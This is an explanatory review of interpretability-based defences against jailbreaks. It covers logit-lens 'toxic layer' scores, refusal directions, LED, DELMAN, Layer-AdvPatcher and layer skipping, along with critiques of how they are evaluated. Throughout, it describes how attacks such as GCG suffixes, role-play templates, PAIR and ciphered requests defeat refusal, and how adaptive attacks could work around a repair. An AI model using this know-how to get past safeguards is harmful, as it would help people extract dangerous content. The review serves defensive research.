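# Finding and strengthening weak layers and neurons in language models to resist jailbreaks

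## Refusal, jailbreaks and the parts of a model that can be edited

Large language models are neural networks that generate text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers train the versions they release as assistants to decline harmful requests, such as requests for help with a violent crime. A jailbreak is a prompt that someone writes or optimises so that the model answers a request it would normally refuse. Many defences filter the prompt or the answer, or train the whole model on more examples of refusal. In another family of defences, researchers record how an attack changes the model's internal computation, look for the layers, attention heads or neurons that fail to support refusal, and change only those. Which of these components researchers measure and edit varies from study to study.

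### How a transformer builds its answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Llama-2-7B, a small model from Meta that recurs throughout this research, has 32 of them. No layer replaces the vector it receives; each one adds something to it. The running total at each token position is the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the update at layer $\ell$ as

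$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Attn is the layer's attention block, which moves information between token positions. MLP is its feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. Over all $L$ layers, the final state is a plain sum:

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \big(\mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)\big),$$

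where $h_0$ is the vector for the token itself. The model multiplies $h_L$ by an "unembedding" matrix $W_U$, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. (The formulas leave out a normalisation step before each block, which for any given input mostly rescales the vector.)

Both blocks split further. An attention block is a sum of heads. At position $t$, it adds

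$$\mathrm{Attn}(h)_t = \sum_{r} W_O^{r} \sum_{t' \le t} A^{r}_{t,t'}\, W_V^{r}\, h_{t'}.$$

Head $r$ assigns a weight $A^{r}_{t,t'}$ to each position up to and including $t$, takes a weighted average of what it finds there, and adds a transformed copy at $t$. A feed-forward block is a sum of neurons. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, describe a neuron $j$ as a pair of vectors, a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. Leaving out constant terms,

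$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = \sum_{j} \sigma(k_j \cdot h)\, v_j.$$

The neuron's activation, $\sigma(k_j \cdot h)$, is a number that depends on how well the current state matches the key, and the neuron adds its value vector scaled by that number. Many recent models use a gated version, with an extra vector in the activation, but the output is still a sum of scaled value vectors. This lets *Weight Patching* (2026) treat heads and neurons alike, as units that add updates to one shared space.

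This additive structure makes it reasonable to consider repairing a single part of the model. For any direction in the space of states, a researcher can split the final state's component along that direction into direct contributions from each head and neuron. But a head in layer 10 also affects the final state indirectly, by changing the input to every later layer, so removing it can change many other terms in the sum.

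### How safety training produces refusal

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, divide training into three stages. Pre-training on a large body of text comes first, then instruction fine-tuning, which teaches the model to do what a prompt asks, then safety fine-tuning. In its simplest form the last stage pairs each harmful request $x$ with a preferred reply $y^p$, usually a refusal, and minimises the loss $\ell(f_\theta(x), y^p)$, which is large when the model with weights $\theta$ gives that reply a low probability. A second method, unlearning, also pushes down the probability of a harmful reply $y^l$ by minimising

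$$\ell(f_\theta(x), y^p) - \gamma\,\ell(f_\theta(x), y^l),$$

with $\gamma$ setting the strength of the push. Direct preference optimisation widens the gap between the two replies too, but measures it relative to the model as it stood before safety training. None of these objectives specifies which layer or neuron should do the work. Where refusal ends up inside the model is something researchers have to find out afterwards.

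Jain and colleagues studied safety fine-tuning in small models that they trained on an artificial language, and ran parallel experiments on Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B. In the artificial language, as in English, the same operation can be safe or unsafe depending on its object, such as designing a cycle or designing a bomb. Safety fine-tuning changed the feed-forward weights only slightly. The change moved unsafe inputs towards the null space of those weights (the inputs that a matrix maps to zero), and safe and unsafe inputs ended up in separate clusters. Jailbreak prompts produced internal states close to those of safe inputs, so the change had little effect on them.

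### Types of jailbreak

Optimised suffixes are strings that an algorithm appends to a harmful request. The algorithm swaps tokens over many rounds and keeps the changes that make a compliant answer more probable. The best-known such algorithm is GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), which Zou and colleagues published in 2023. It needs access to a model's weights, but a suffix found on one model can also work on another.

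Role-play templates place the request in a fictional scene or persona, so that answering appears to be part of the role-play. Other attacks reword the request but keep its aim, for example by translating it, writing it in an unusual script, framing it persuasively or having another model rephrase it repeatedly. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) covers these families as well as in-context demonstrations, where the prompt contains examples of a model complying.

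Jain and colleagues adopt two explanations of why such prompts work, both from a 2023 study by Wei and colleagues. The first is competing objectives, where the prompt sets the model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse, as many templates do. The second is mismatched generalisation. Safety training covers far less than pre-training, so a model may understand a request in a form it never learned to refuse. The experiments in *Recoverable but Unused* (2026) fit the second explanation. When a request is written in an altered script, a model can recover its meaning and still fail to refuse.

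Some types of jailbreak succeed much more often than others. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven attacks on eight models with publicly available weights. Role-play and template attacks drew unsafe answers 35.7% of the time on average, and attacks that wrap the request in a structured format did so 32.8% of the time. The averages for encodings, direct orders to ignore the rules and small changes to the text were all between 12.0% and 14.9%. The low figure for encodings may partly reflect models failing to decode the request rather than refusing it. The benchmark also covers only attackers without access to the weights, so it excludes suffixes optimised directly against the model being tested.

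### Tools for finding and changing components

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal states while the model itself stays fixed. For a yes-or-no property, such as whether a request is harmful, it computes

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{sigmoid}(w \cdot h_\ell + b)$$

and fits $w$ and $b$ to labelled examples. High accuracy on fresh examples means that the property is decodable from layer $\ell$. It does not mean that later layers use it, and the probe may have latched on to something that merely accompanies the property.

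The logit lens shows which words a model would favour if it stopped at a given layer. A researcher multiplies that layer's intermediate state by the model's own unembedding matrix, $W_U h_\ell$, which requires no training. The results are rough in early layers, whose states may not be in the format that the output step uses.

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, combined simple classifiers with the logit lens. They trained the classifiers on the state at the last token of the prompt, layer by layer, to separate malicious requests from ordinary ones. Accuracy was near chance before the first layer, approached 80% after it and passed 95% a few layers later. Base models, which have had no safety training, scored about as well as chat models. The chat models differed in their middle layers, roughly layers 16 to 24 in Llama-2-7B-chat, where the logit lens gave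 words like "sorry" and "unsafe" for malicious requests. With jailbreak prompts, the classifiers on early layers still flagged the request, but the middle-layer words became ambiguous. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a jailbreak breaks the link between recognising harm and refusing.

The classifier result is less certain than its accuracy suggests. The malicious requests came from three public benchmarks, while GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the ordinary ones, so a classifier could tell them apart partly by style. Chance-level accuracy before the first layer doesn't rule this out, because the last token's vector contains nothing about the rest of the prompt at that point. The result also appears to conflict with the finding of Jain and colleagues that jailbreak prompts produce internal states similar to those of safe prompts. The two teams measured different things, and a trained classifier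 can separate states that lie close together. The disagreement still matters for repair, because a repair in the middle layers has a signal to amplify if malicious requests remain distinguishable during a jailbreak, but much less of one if their states already resemble those of harmless prompts.

Probes and the logit lens only observe. To test whether a component has an effect, researchers intervene on it. In ablation they replace its output with zeros or with an average value. In activation patching they replace it with the output that the same component produced on a different prompt. Zhang and colleagues write both as

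$$\Delta F(o) = F(\mathrm{do}(o \leftarrow \tilde{o})) - F(o),$$

where $o$ is the component's normal output, $\tilde{o}$ the replacement, and $F$ a number of interest, such as the probability that the answer begins with "Sorry".

Suppose a model refuses a plain request but answers the same request inside a role-play template. A researcher can run the template again and insert one head's output from the plain run. If the model now refuses, the attack worked partly by changing that head's output. If it still answers, the result is harder to interpret, because other components may compensate for that head. Each test also requires a run of the model, so researchers often rank components first by gradient, which measures how fast $F$ changes with small changes in $o$, and test only the highest-ranked ones.

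The refusal direction summarises refusal as a single vector. Arditi and colleagues defined it in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) as a difference of averages,

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}},$$

where each $\mu$ is the mean residual-stream state over a set of requests, at one layer and one token position. This produces many candidates. They keep the one that best switches refusal off when they remove it and on when they add it, with little other change in behaviour. With $\hat{r}$ as the same vector scaled to length one, removal and addition are

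$$h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot \hat{r})\,\hat{r} \qquad \text{and} \qquad h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,\hat{r}.$$

Other studies define the contrast differently. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) compares refused requests with answered ones, averaging activations either over the tokens that end the prompt or over all of the model's written reasoning. The choice of contrast matters for jailbreaks because a successful jailbreak is a harmful request that the model answers. It is grouped with the harmful requests when harmful requests are compared with harmless ones, but with the answered requests when refused requests are compared with answered ones.

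Barez and colleagues point out that a single direction can steer refusal even if the model also represents refusal in other ways. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) argues for a broader account than a single direction, and *Recoverable but Unused* finds that a single direction does not account for some refusals of rewritten requests.

Researchers can change a component permanently by editing its weights by hand or by fine-tuning, which means continuing the training on new examples. They can fine-tune the whole model or only selected layers. Low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) keeps the original weight matrix $W$ fixed and learns two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it, so that the layer uses $W + BA$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a correction of rank 8, $B$ and $A$ together contain 65,536 numbers, compared with about 16.8 million in $W$. Such a small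 correction takes little compute to train and little space to store, but it can still change the model's behaviour a great deal.

### Attack success rate

The standard measure of a jailbreak, and so of a defence, is the attack success rate:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{\text{responses under attack that a judge rates as harmful compliance}}{\text{all responses under attack}}.$$

The rate of unsafe answers under attack means little without the rate for the same requests in plain form. In the benchmark by Maple and colleagues, models gave unsafe answers to 18.65% of prompts under attack and 11.08% of the plain requests. The attacks had a much clearer effect on requests about violent crimes, where the rate rose from 1.56% to 16.67%.

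*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* treats the number of attempts per request as one of the evaluation choices that change conclusions. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, an attacker with ten attempts succeeds at least once about 65% of the time. Two papers can therefore report 10% and 65% for the same attack on the same model, depending on whether they allow one attempt or ten.

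Measured jailbreak success also depends on the judge that decides whether an attack worked. Early studies searched answers for stock refusal phrases and counted any answer without one as a success, even if it was useless or off topic. Later judges are mostly language models or trained classifiers. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six of them with human labels. The best, JADES, splits the harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each. It agreed with the human label on 92.3% of 400 responses and wrongly counted 5.8% of the failed attacks as successes. StrongREJECT, which first checks for refusal and then rates how specific and convincing the answer is, came second. The JailbreakBench judge, which asks a language model for one overall verdict, did worse. On a harder set without any outright refusals, human labels confirmed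 only 64.7% of the jailbreaks that this judge had marked as successful.

Such errors do not cancel when one compares a model before and after a repair. If the true rate is $\alpha$, the expected measured rate is

$$\mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha),$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts. Take a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 20%. A defence that cuts the true rate from 50% to 10% will appear to cut it from 55% to 27%. The distortion is worse when the error rates differ between the two systems, a case that *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) works through. Edited models are a likely place for this. If an edit damages a model so that it produces garbled text, a phrase-matching judge will count the garble as a successful attack, and a judge that looks for usable content will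 count it as a successful defence.

In a check against human labels, the judges in Maple and colleagues' benchmark missed 16.4% of harmful responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. By the formula above, a judge with those error rates would give any model an expected rate of at least 37.9%, yet the benchmark's overall rate under attack is 18.65%. The error rates from the check therefore cannot hold across the whole run, so they can't be used directly to correct the published figures.

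Studies of internal components often measure refusal with a refusal score, which doesn't require generating a full answer or having a judge rate it. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) computes this score from the probabilities at the first token of the answer, comparing words typical of refusal with all the others. The score therefore miscounts an answer as a refusal when the model begins with an apology and then complies.

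### The argument for repairing weak components

The idea of finding weak components and strengthening them goes back at least to *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing* (2024). As a defence it depends on four premises:

1. Researchers can identify the weak components.
2. Those components contribute to the jailbreak's success.
3. Changing them raises refusal under attack without making the model refuse harmless requests.
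4. New attacks cannot work around the change.

Premise 1 cannot be checked until "weak" is defined. Ablation finds the components that refusal depends on, but those components may be working well. A weak component is one that fails to support refusal, which can happen in several ways. So even if a method picks out the same layers every time, on any set of prompts, those layers may not be weak in a sense that matters to an attacker.

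The second premise is about cause. A late layer that favours compliant words during a jailbreak may be responding correctly to an input that earlier layers have already represented as harmless. Probes and the logit lens cannot distinguish this from a fault in the late layer itself. Zhang and colleagues rate the evidence from probes as weak and that from the logit lens as correlational, and reserve "strong" for methods that intervene. Patching is the natural test because it can show whether restoring one component's normal output restores refusal.

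Barez and colleagues note that finding a mechanism and confirming its role does not guarantee control over the behaviour. One reason is that single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so a change meant for refusal also affects whatever else the neuron does. The typical side effect is over-refusal, in which the model declines harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. A low attack success rate alone is not evidence for premise 3, because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero.

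Premise 4 is the most demanding because it covers attacks that do not exist yet, including adaptive attacks by someone who knows the defence and optimises against the repaired model. The transformer's additive structure gives a reason to doubt it. Suppose a repair makes one layer add a fixed extra amount along the refusal direction. The final state is still a sum over all the layers, so an attacker needs only to find a prompt that reduces the other terms along that direction by the same amount.

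## Weakness as a low tendency to refuse: layers that lean towards compliance

One definition of a weak layer uses the logit lens, which decodes the model's state after each layer into words. During a successful jailbreak, a researcher checks how strongly each decoded state favours the word the model then uses to comply. A layer counts as weak if the model would probably comply if it stopped at that layer. Zhao, Li and colleagues used this measurement to build a defence called Layer-specific Editing (LED) in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing*.

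### The toxic score

Zhao and colleagues call such layers "toxic" and score each one by

$$T(h_\ell) = \frac{v_\ell(t_{\text{toxic}})}{\max_t v_\ell(t)}.$$

Here $v_\ell$ is the logit-lens reading of the state $h_\ell$, with one value for each token in the vocabulary. The token $t_{\text{toxic}}$ is the one the full model produces in its harmful answer. A layer is toxic if its score, averaged over a set of successful jailbreak prompts, exceeds 0.5.

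In the paper's example, a layer gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.6 and "Sure" a probability of 0.4, and the jailbroken model then outputs "Sure". The layer's score is 0.4/0.6, or 0.67, so it is classed as toxic even though "Sorry" is still the more probable word when the layer is decoded on its own. Under this threshold, a layer is toxic if its most probable word is less than twice as probable as the harmful one.

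The paper describes the values $v_\ell$ as logits (raw scores before conversion to probabilities) in some places and as probabilities in others. The example fits probabilities, since its values add up to one. In that case the score depends only on the gap between two raw scores,

$$T = e^{\,z_{\text{toxic}} - z_{\max}},$$

and the threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a gap of about 0.69. A ratio of raw scores would behave badly, because adding the same constant to every raw score changes the ratio without changing the model's behaviour.

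The pseudocode in the appendix instead divides the highest value among refusal words by the highest value overall, and selects layers where the result is below 0.5. In the example above, that gives 0.6/0.6, or 1, so the pseudocode would not select the layer that counts as toxic under the main text's rule. Anyone rebuilding LED has to choose between the two rules. For both models they repaired, Zhao and colleagues settled on layers 29, 30 and 31, the last three of 32 (counting from 0).

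### Finding the layers to edit

LED edits layers other than the toxic ones. To choose them, Zhao and colleagues removed one block of consecutive layers at a time from a model and gave the shortened model harmful requests with no jailbreak. They tried blocks starting at each layer from layer 1, up to about half the model's depth. Whenever a shortened model gave a harmful answer, they added one to the count of every layer in the missing block. The layers with the highest counts are the "safety layers".

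They ran this on Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B, Vicuna-7B (a chat model built on Llama) and Mistral-7B, with 100 requests from AdvBench, a public collection of harmful requests. In all four models the counts were concentrated in the early layers and included almost no late ones. For some requests, removing layers 3 to 5 of Llama-2-7B turned a refusal into compliance. The early peak is stronger evidence than it looks, because the pseudocode counts every successful block and a middle layer belongs to many more blocks than layer 1 does, so chance alone would favour the middle.

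The function of the removed layers is less clear. Zhao and colleagues note that some early layers are also essential for understanding the prompt, and that many shortened models produced nonsense, which their GPT-4 judge did not count as harmful. A model without layers 3 to 5 might answer a harmful request because it has lost a mechanism for refusing, or because it no longer represents the request as harmful but still represents enough of it to reply.

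Safety layers are critical because the model stops refusing plain requests without them, but they are not weak in the sense that the toxic score measures. LED therefore uses one test to find the layers that refusal depends on, which it edits, and another to find the layers where compliance shows up, which it monitors during training. Other researchers look for the same kind of dependence in single "safety neurons".

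### Training early layers on what late layers decode to

The training data are pairs of a plain harmful request $x$ and a safe reply $y$. For each toxic layer $t$, LED decodes the state $h_t$ and computes the loss

$$L_t = -\log P(y \mid x, h_t),$$

which is large when that layer's state gives the refusal a low probability. The gradient of this loss measures how a small change in the weights of an earlier layer, say layer 4, would alter what layer 29 decodes to. LED applies the resulting update to each edited layer, and does so for all three toxic layers in turn.

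Zhao and colleagues give two reasons for not editing the toxic layers' own weights. Earlier studies had found that knowledge can still be retrieved from a model after edits meant to erase it, and nobody can list all the prompts that might retrieve it. They also wanted more of the network to take part in refusal because, in the removal test, only a few early layers had done so. They therefore added middle layers to the set they edited, which became layers 2 to 6 and 13 to 15 in Mistral-7B, and layers 4 to 6 and 13 to 15 in Llama-2-7B.

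Layer 31 is the last layer, so one of the three targets is the model's ordinary output. In effect, LED fine-tunes six or eight layers on refusals and also requires the two layers before the last to decode to a refusal.

### Results on Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B

Both models date from 2023, but Llama-2-7B had thorough safety training and Mistral-7B had little. Zhao and colleagues took 200 harmful requests from a 2023 competition for the training pairs, and used a separate set of 500 jailbreak prompts to compute the toxic layers. The training pairs contained no jailbreak prompts, so any protection the edit gives against jailbreaks has carried over from plain harmful requests.

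The tests used GCG and four other attacks. In PAIR, a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request based on the target's answers. AutoDAN evolves readable prompts with a genetic algorithm, GPTFuzzer mutates human-written templates, and DeepInception nests the request in layers of fiction. The comparison defences included low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) on the same data, applied to every attention and feed-forward block, and SafeDecoding, which uses fine-tuning to raise the probability of refusal words as the model generates text. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

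| Model and defence | Plain request | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | GPTFuzzer | DeepInception |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, none | 64.8 | 100 | 85.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mistral-7B, LoRA | 32.1 | 34.2 | 34.6 | 58.8 | 39.6 | 71.0 |
| Mistral-7B, SafeDecoding | 0 | 14.6 | 18.6 | 12.5 | 15.0 | 18.5 |
| Mistral-7B, LED | 0 | 10.9 | 8.1 | 11.2 | 13.4 | 13.1 |
| Llama-2-7B, none | 0 | 43.3 | 2.1 | 26.5 | 23.5 | 8.7 |
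| Llama-2-7B, LoRA | 0 | 12.8 | 0 | 18.5 | 8.8 | 5.2 |
| Llama-2-7B, SafeDecoding | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.6 | 0.4 |
| Llama-2-7B, LED | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Across the five attacks on Mistral-7B, the average success rate is 11.3% with LED, 47.6% with LoRA and 15.8% with SafeDecoding. The LoRA model still answers a third of plain harmful requests after training on refusals, which suggests that its training was too light and that this accounts for part of LED's large margin over it. Zhao and colleagues report that LoRA improved considerably with more data but still did worse than LED. SafeDecoding is a stronger baseline, coming within five points of LED without selecting any layers as weak.

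Limiting LoRA to the safety layers helped little, except against GPTFuzzer. Zhao and colleagues infer that LED's advantage comes from training several late layers towards refusal, where LoRA trains only the final output. This would be the best evidence that the toxic score picks out something useful. To test it, one would run LED with layer 31 as the only target and everything else unchanged. Their published ablation varies the edited layers instead, on Mistral-7B:

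| Edited layers | PAIR | AutoDAN | GPTFuzzer | DeepInception | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 85.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 7.26 |
| 4 | 12.3 | 17.7 | 13.3 | 39.9 | 6.94 |
| 13 | 19.0 | 24.8 | 15.0 | 43.0 | 7.13 |
| 26 | 78.4 | 78.8 | 93.6 | 96.2 | 7.04 |
| 2–9 | 5.0 | 6.5 | 9.4 | 13.4 | 6.64 |
| 2–6, 13–15 | 8.1 | 11.2 | 13.4 | 13.1 | 7.08 |
| 2–6, 26–28 | 13.4 | 24.6 | 26.7 | 32.7 | 6.78 |

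Editing layer 4 alone cuts PAIR's success from 85% to 12.3%, while editing layer 26 alone only cuts it to 78.4%. Zhao and colleagues take this to confirm that early layers are crucial. But editing layer 13, which is not one of the safety layers, works nearly as well as editing layer 4 and lowers the MT-Bench score less. A layer's position may explain these results better than any special role in safety, since a change at layer 4 or 13 can affect many more later layers than a change at layer 26, which has only five after it.

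Surprisingly, in the last row, adding layers 26 to 28 to the five safety layers gives worse protection against PAIR, AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer than editing layer 4 alone. This may be because training can easily reduce the loss through the late layers, by raising the probability of "Sorry" for requests that already look harmful. That would do little to block disguised requests.

The last column shows scores from MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation in which a language model grades the answers out of ten. LED lowers the score from 7.26 to 7.08 on Mistral-7B and from 6.55 to 6.48 on Llama-2-7B. When Zhao and colleagues edited only early layers, the score fell to 6.64, which they attribute to over-refusal. They did not measure over-refusal directly, so we don't know how much of it remains in the recommended version.

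They also do not say that they reran the attacks on the edited model. Their results for another defence, a filter that rejects unnatural-looking text, suggest that they reused prompts. With the filter in place, the success rates of PAIR, AutoDAN, GPTFuzzer and DeepInception match the undefended rates to the decimal on both models, which would be unlikely if they had rerun attacks that involve random choices. If they tested LED in the same way, the table shows how well it resists prompts optimised against the unedited model. In the introduction, they warn that adaptive attacks may overcome other defences.

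### Later tests of LED

The most informative follow-up is *DELMAN*, in which Wang, Weng and colleagues (2025) propose a competing method. They found no official code for LED, so they rebuilt it from its description and trained it on 200 requests from the benchmark HarmBench. The rebuilt LED cut the average success rate of GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR from 82.1% to 8.8% on Vicuna-7B, and from 23.2% to 2.6% on Llama-2-7B. LED therefore still reduced attack success when another group rebuilt it and used different data. The reduction was less even than the original figures suggest, since LED did well on HarmBench requests but struggled on three datasets it had not trained on.

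In the rebuild, LED lowered the MT-Bench score far more, from 6.77 to 3.70 on Vicuna-7B and from 6.89 to 5.80 on Llama-2-7B, where Zhao and colleagues had lost only 0.07 points. Scores on seven narrower tasks, such as answering yes-or-no questions or summarising a dialogue, mostly changed little. Wang and colleagues point out that MT-Bench uses conversations over several turns, so it may reveal damage that short tasks with fixed answers do not. The rebuild may also have used worse settings than the original. Either way, how much utility LED loses depends heavily on training details other than the choice of layers.

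DELMAN directly calculates changes to feed-forward weights so that the internal pattern for a harmful word leads to a refusal. It reached 6.7% on Vicuna-7B, slightly better than LED. It edits layers 7 and 8, a choice based on earlier research on correcting facts in language models, without any test for weakness under jailbreaks. DELMAN and LED differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but a defence can evidently do as well as LED without locating toxic layers.

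*EVA* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) extended DELMAN and compared it with LED on newer models. LED lowered MT-Bench scores by 0.50 points on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.95 on Qwen2.5-7B, both from 2024. On one A40 graphics card, LED took 6.2 hours to train on Vicuna-7B, compared with 1.5 hours for LoRA and 0.4 for EVA. A method that edits only a few layers can therefore still be slow to train and reduce the quality of a model's responses.

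Wang and colleagues generated new attacks on the edited model for their own edit, but not for LED. The average success rate rose from 6.8% to 11.2% on Vicuna-7B and from 1.2% to 11.3% on Qwen2.5-7B, and stayed below 1% on both Llama models. These figures give a rough idea of how much testing with reused prompts can overstate an edit's strength. On Qwen2.5-7B, the new attacks succeeded about nine times as often as the reused ones, even though they used the same settings and no knowledge of how the edit worked.

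### Whether a toxic layer is at fault

LED's name for the late layers implies that something is wrong with them. The toxic score can't establish this, because it decodes the residual stream, which includes what earlier layers added. Suppose that after layer 28 the raw score of "Sure" is 2.0 higher than that of "Sorry", and that layer 29 then adds 0.5 in favour of "Sorry". "Sure" still leads by 1.5, so layer 29 gets the highest possible toxic score, 1, even though it pushed the model towards refusal. Decoding the layer's own update, $h_{29} - h_{28}$, would show that it favoured "Sorry".

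The definition is also partly circular. The toxic token is the one the model ends up producing, so if the model always picks its most probable token, the last layer's score is 1 in every successful jailbreak. The states just before it will usually decode to something similar, since they are only a few updates away from the final state. The same pattern would probably appear on harmless prompts, with the first word of a helpful answer in place of the toxic token. Comparing the two kinds of prompt would show whether high scores at layers 29 to 31 are related to jailbreaks or only reflect how close these layers are to the output.

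Zhao and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks mainly interfere with the later layers, and they do have some evidence for this. They collected 50 jailbreak prompts from GCG and AutoDAN and altered each one step by step into two other versions, a plain harmful request that the model refused and a harmless request. When they compared the model's internal states layer by layer, all three versions looked alike up to about layer 10. The harmless version diverged from the other two from layer 11 onwards, while the jailbreak and the refused request stayed similar through the middle layers and separated only in the later ones.

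If that is right, the late layers receive roughly the same input in both cases and turn it into different answers, which would support calling them weak. But a similarity score over thousands of dimensions can miss a difference in a single direction. The jailbreak and the refused request share a topic and most of their words, so their states could be very similar overall and still differ along the refusal direction. Zhou and colleagues found in a logit-lens study that refusal words fade in the middle layers during a jailbreak, which is a reason to suspect such a difference well before layer 29.

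Activation patching could show whether the fault lies in the late layers or earlier. A researcher would run the model on a jailbreak prompt and replace its middle-layer state with the state from the version of the prompt that it refuses. If the model then refuses, the late layers work properly on a normal input and the fault lies earlier. If it still complies, the late layers, or what they read from other token positions, are part of the problem. LED's success is some evidence for the first outcome, because layers 29 to 31 decode to a refusal after LED edits only other layers.

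The *SafeLLM* (2025) defence ranks layers by their measured causal effect on the generation of harmful tokens, and updates only the feed-forward blocks of the highest-ranked ones. This excludes layers whose states contain a harmful word only because earlier layers put it there. But it can still include layers that write out whatever answer the model has begun, since they affect the tokens even if they aren't the reason the model gave a harmful answer.

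### Unlearning the answers that toxic layers produce

*Layer-Level Self-Exposure and Patch* (2025) also looks for layers that favour compliance, but its defence, Layer-AdvPatcher, edits the layers it selects. Its toxic score is based on affirmative words in general, such as "Sure", while LED's score tracks the particular token the model produced.

The method first scores the layers on harmful requests and selects some as toxic. It then trains those layers to comply more readily, so that the model generates a wide range of harmful answers and exposes failures that a fixed dataset would miss. Finally, it applies unlearning to these answers, which lowers their probability in the selected layers while keeping the model's answers to harmless requests stable. Zhao and colleagues left toxic layers alone because nobody can list everything that should be removed. The second step addresses this problem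 by having the model generate the examples, which makes the list longer, though it still contains only what the model happened to produce.

The tests again used Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, with GCG, PAIR and DeepInception as attacks. The results on Mistral-7B are hard to interpret. Under GCG and PAIR, the average harmfulness score from a GPT judge fell after the repair, but the attack success rate rose. This could happen if, for instance, the success rate counts every answer without a stock refusal phrase and the repaired model gives vague or useless answers instead of refusing. But another table in the same paper shows two columns of these results swapped, so at least one of the tables contains an error.

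The defence had hardly any effect on attacks that put the request in a cipher, possibly because it treats affirmative words as the sign of weakness. A model that replies to a coded request in the same code can comply without beginning with "Sure", so training against such openings would have little effect.

Layer-AdvPatcher also edits different layers from the ones where the toxic score peaks in the paper's own figure, so a successful repair is weak evidence that the score finds the right layers. If late layers only pass on an earlier failure, unlearning at those layers suppresses particular answers without changing how the model represents the request. A new kind of prompt could then elicit an answer that the unlearning didn't cover.

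### Skipping the layers that separate jailbreaks from harmless prompts

A third defence changes no weights. In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) find the layers whose states best distinguish jailbreak prompts from benign ones, call these layers susceptible, and skip them while the model runs. They don't use "Sure" or "Sorry" to identify the layers, but like the other two defences, theirs treats certain layers as the place where a jailbreak takes effect.

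For each layer, they stack the states of $N$ prompts, each with $T$ tokens and $d$ numbers per token, into a three-dimensional array $X$ and approximate it as a sum of 20 simple products:

$$X \approx \sum_{r=1}^{20} a_r \circ b_r \circ c_r.$$

The vectors $a_r$ have one entry per prompt, so together they summarise each prompt in 20 numbers. A linear probe learns to tell jailbreaks from benign prompts using these numbers. For a new prompt, the system projects the state $x$ at each layer onto the learned patterns, $z = W^\top x$, and the probe turns $z$ into a probability $p$ that the prompt is a jailbreak. Wherever $p$ exceeds 0.7, the model skips that layer and passes the state on unchanged. The skipped layers can therefore differ between prompts, and for most benign prompts few layers should cross the threshold.

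Kadali and Papalexakis tried this with 100 jailbreak prompts and 100 benign ones on an "abliterated" copy of Llama-3.1-8B, whose safety behaviour had been deliberately removed. Skipping whole layers stopped 78 of the jailbreaks, and the model still answered 94 of the benign prompts properly. Skipping only the attention blocks did worse, stopping 61 jailbreaks and leaving 92 benign prompts properly answered. Most of the jailbreaks that got through gave the model a persona and repeated the instruction throughout the prompt.

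"Blocked" here covers any output that was not harmful, including truncated, repetitive and incoherent text. An abliterated model has little refusal left to restore, so skipping layers probably just broke the answer in many of the 78 cases. Kadali and Papalexakis also do not report how many of the same 100 prompts succeeded without skipping, so some of the 78 may have failed anyway. The test prompts came from the same collection as the jailbreaks in the training data, and none used GCG, PAIR or similar optimisation methods.

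The method's success may come entirely from its classifier. Once the classifier recognises a jailbreak, disabling several layers may make the answer incoherent, whichever layers they are. Skipping the same number of low-scoring layers on the same prompts would test this. If that blocked as many jailbreaks, the method would in effect be a jailbreak detector, and returning a fixed refusal message would work better than skipping layers.

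The word "susceptible" is also questionable, because a layer whose states clearly separate jailbreaks from benign prompts carries the information a defence needs and could just as well be called strong. Zhao and colleagues valued the early layers for much the same reason, believing that they help the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The label matters for repair, because a strong layer's signal should be amplified, while a susceptible layer should be bypassed.

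Kadali and Papalexakis write that high separability between jailbreak and ordinary prompts at a layer is not evidence that the layer causes the jailbreak. They also found that the two kinds of prompt separate early in the network in all eight models they examined, including base models with no safety training and Mamba, which is not a transformer. Because the separation appears even without safety training, it cannot by itself be a fault in that training. It may largely reflect that jailbreak prompts, with their personas and lists of rules, read differently from ordinary ones.

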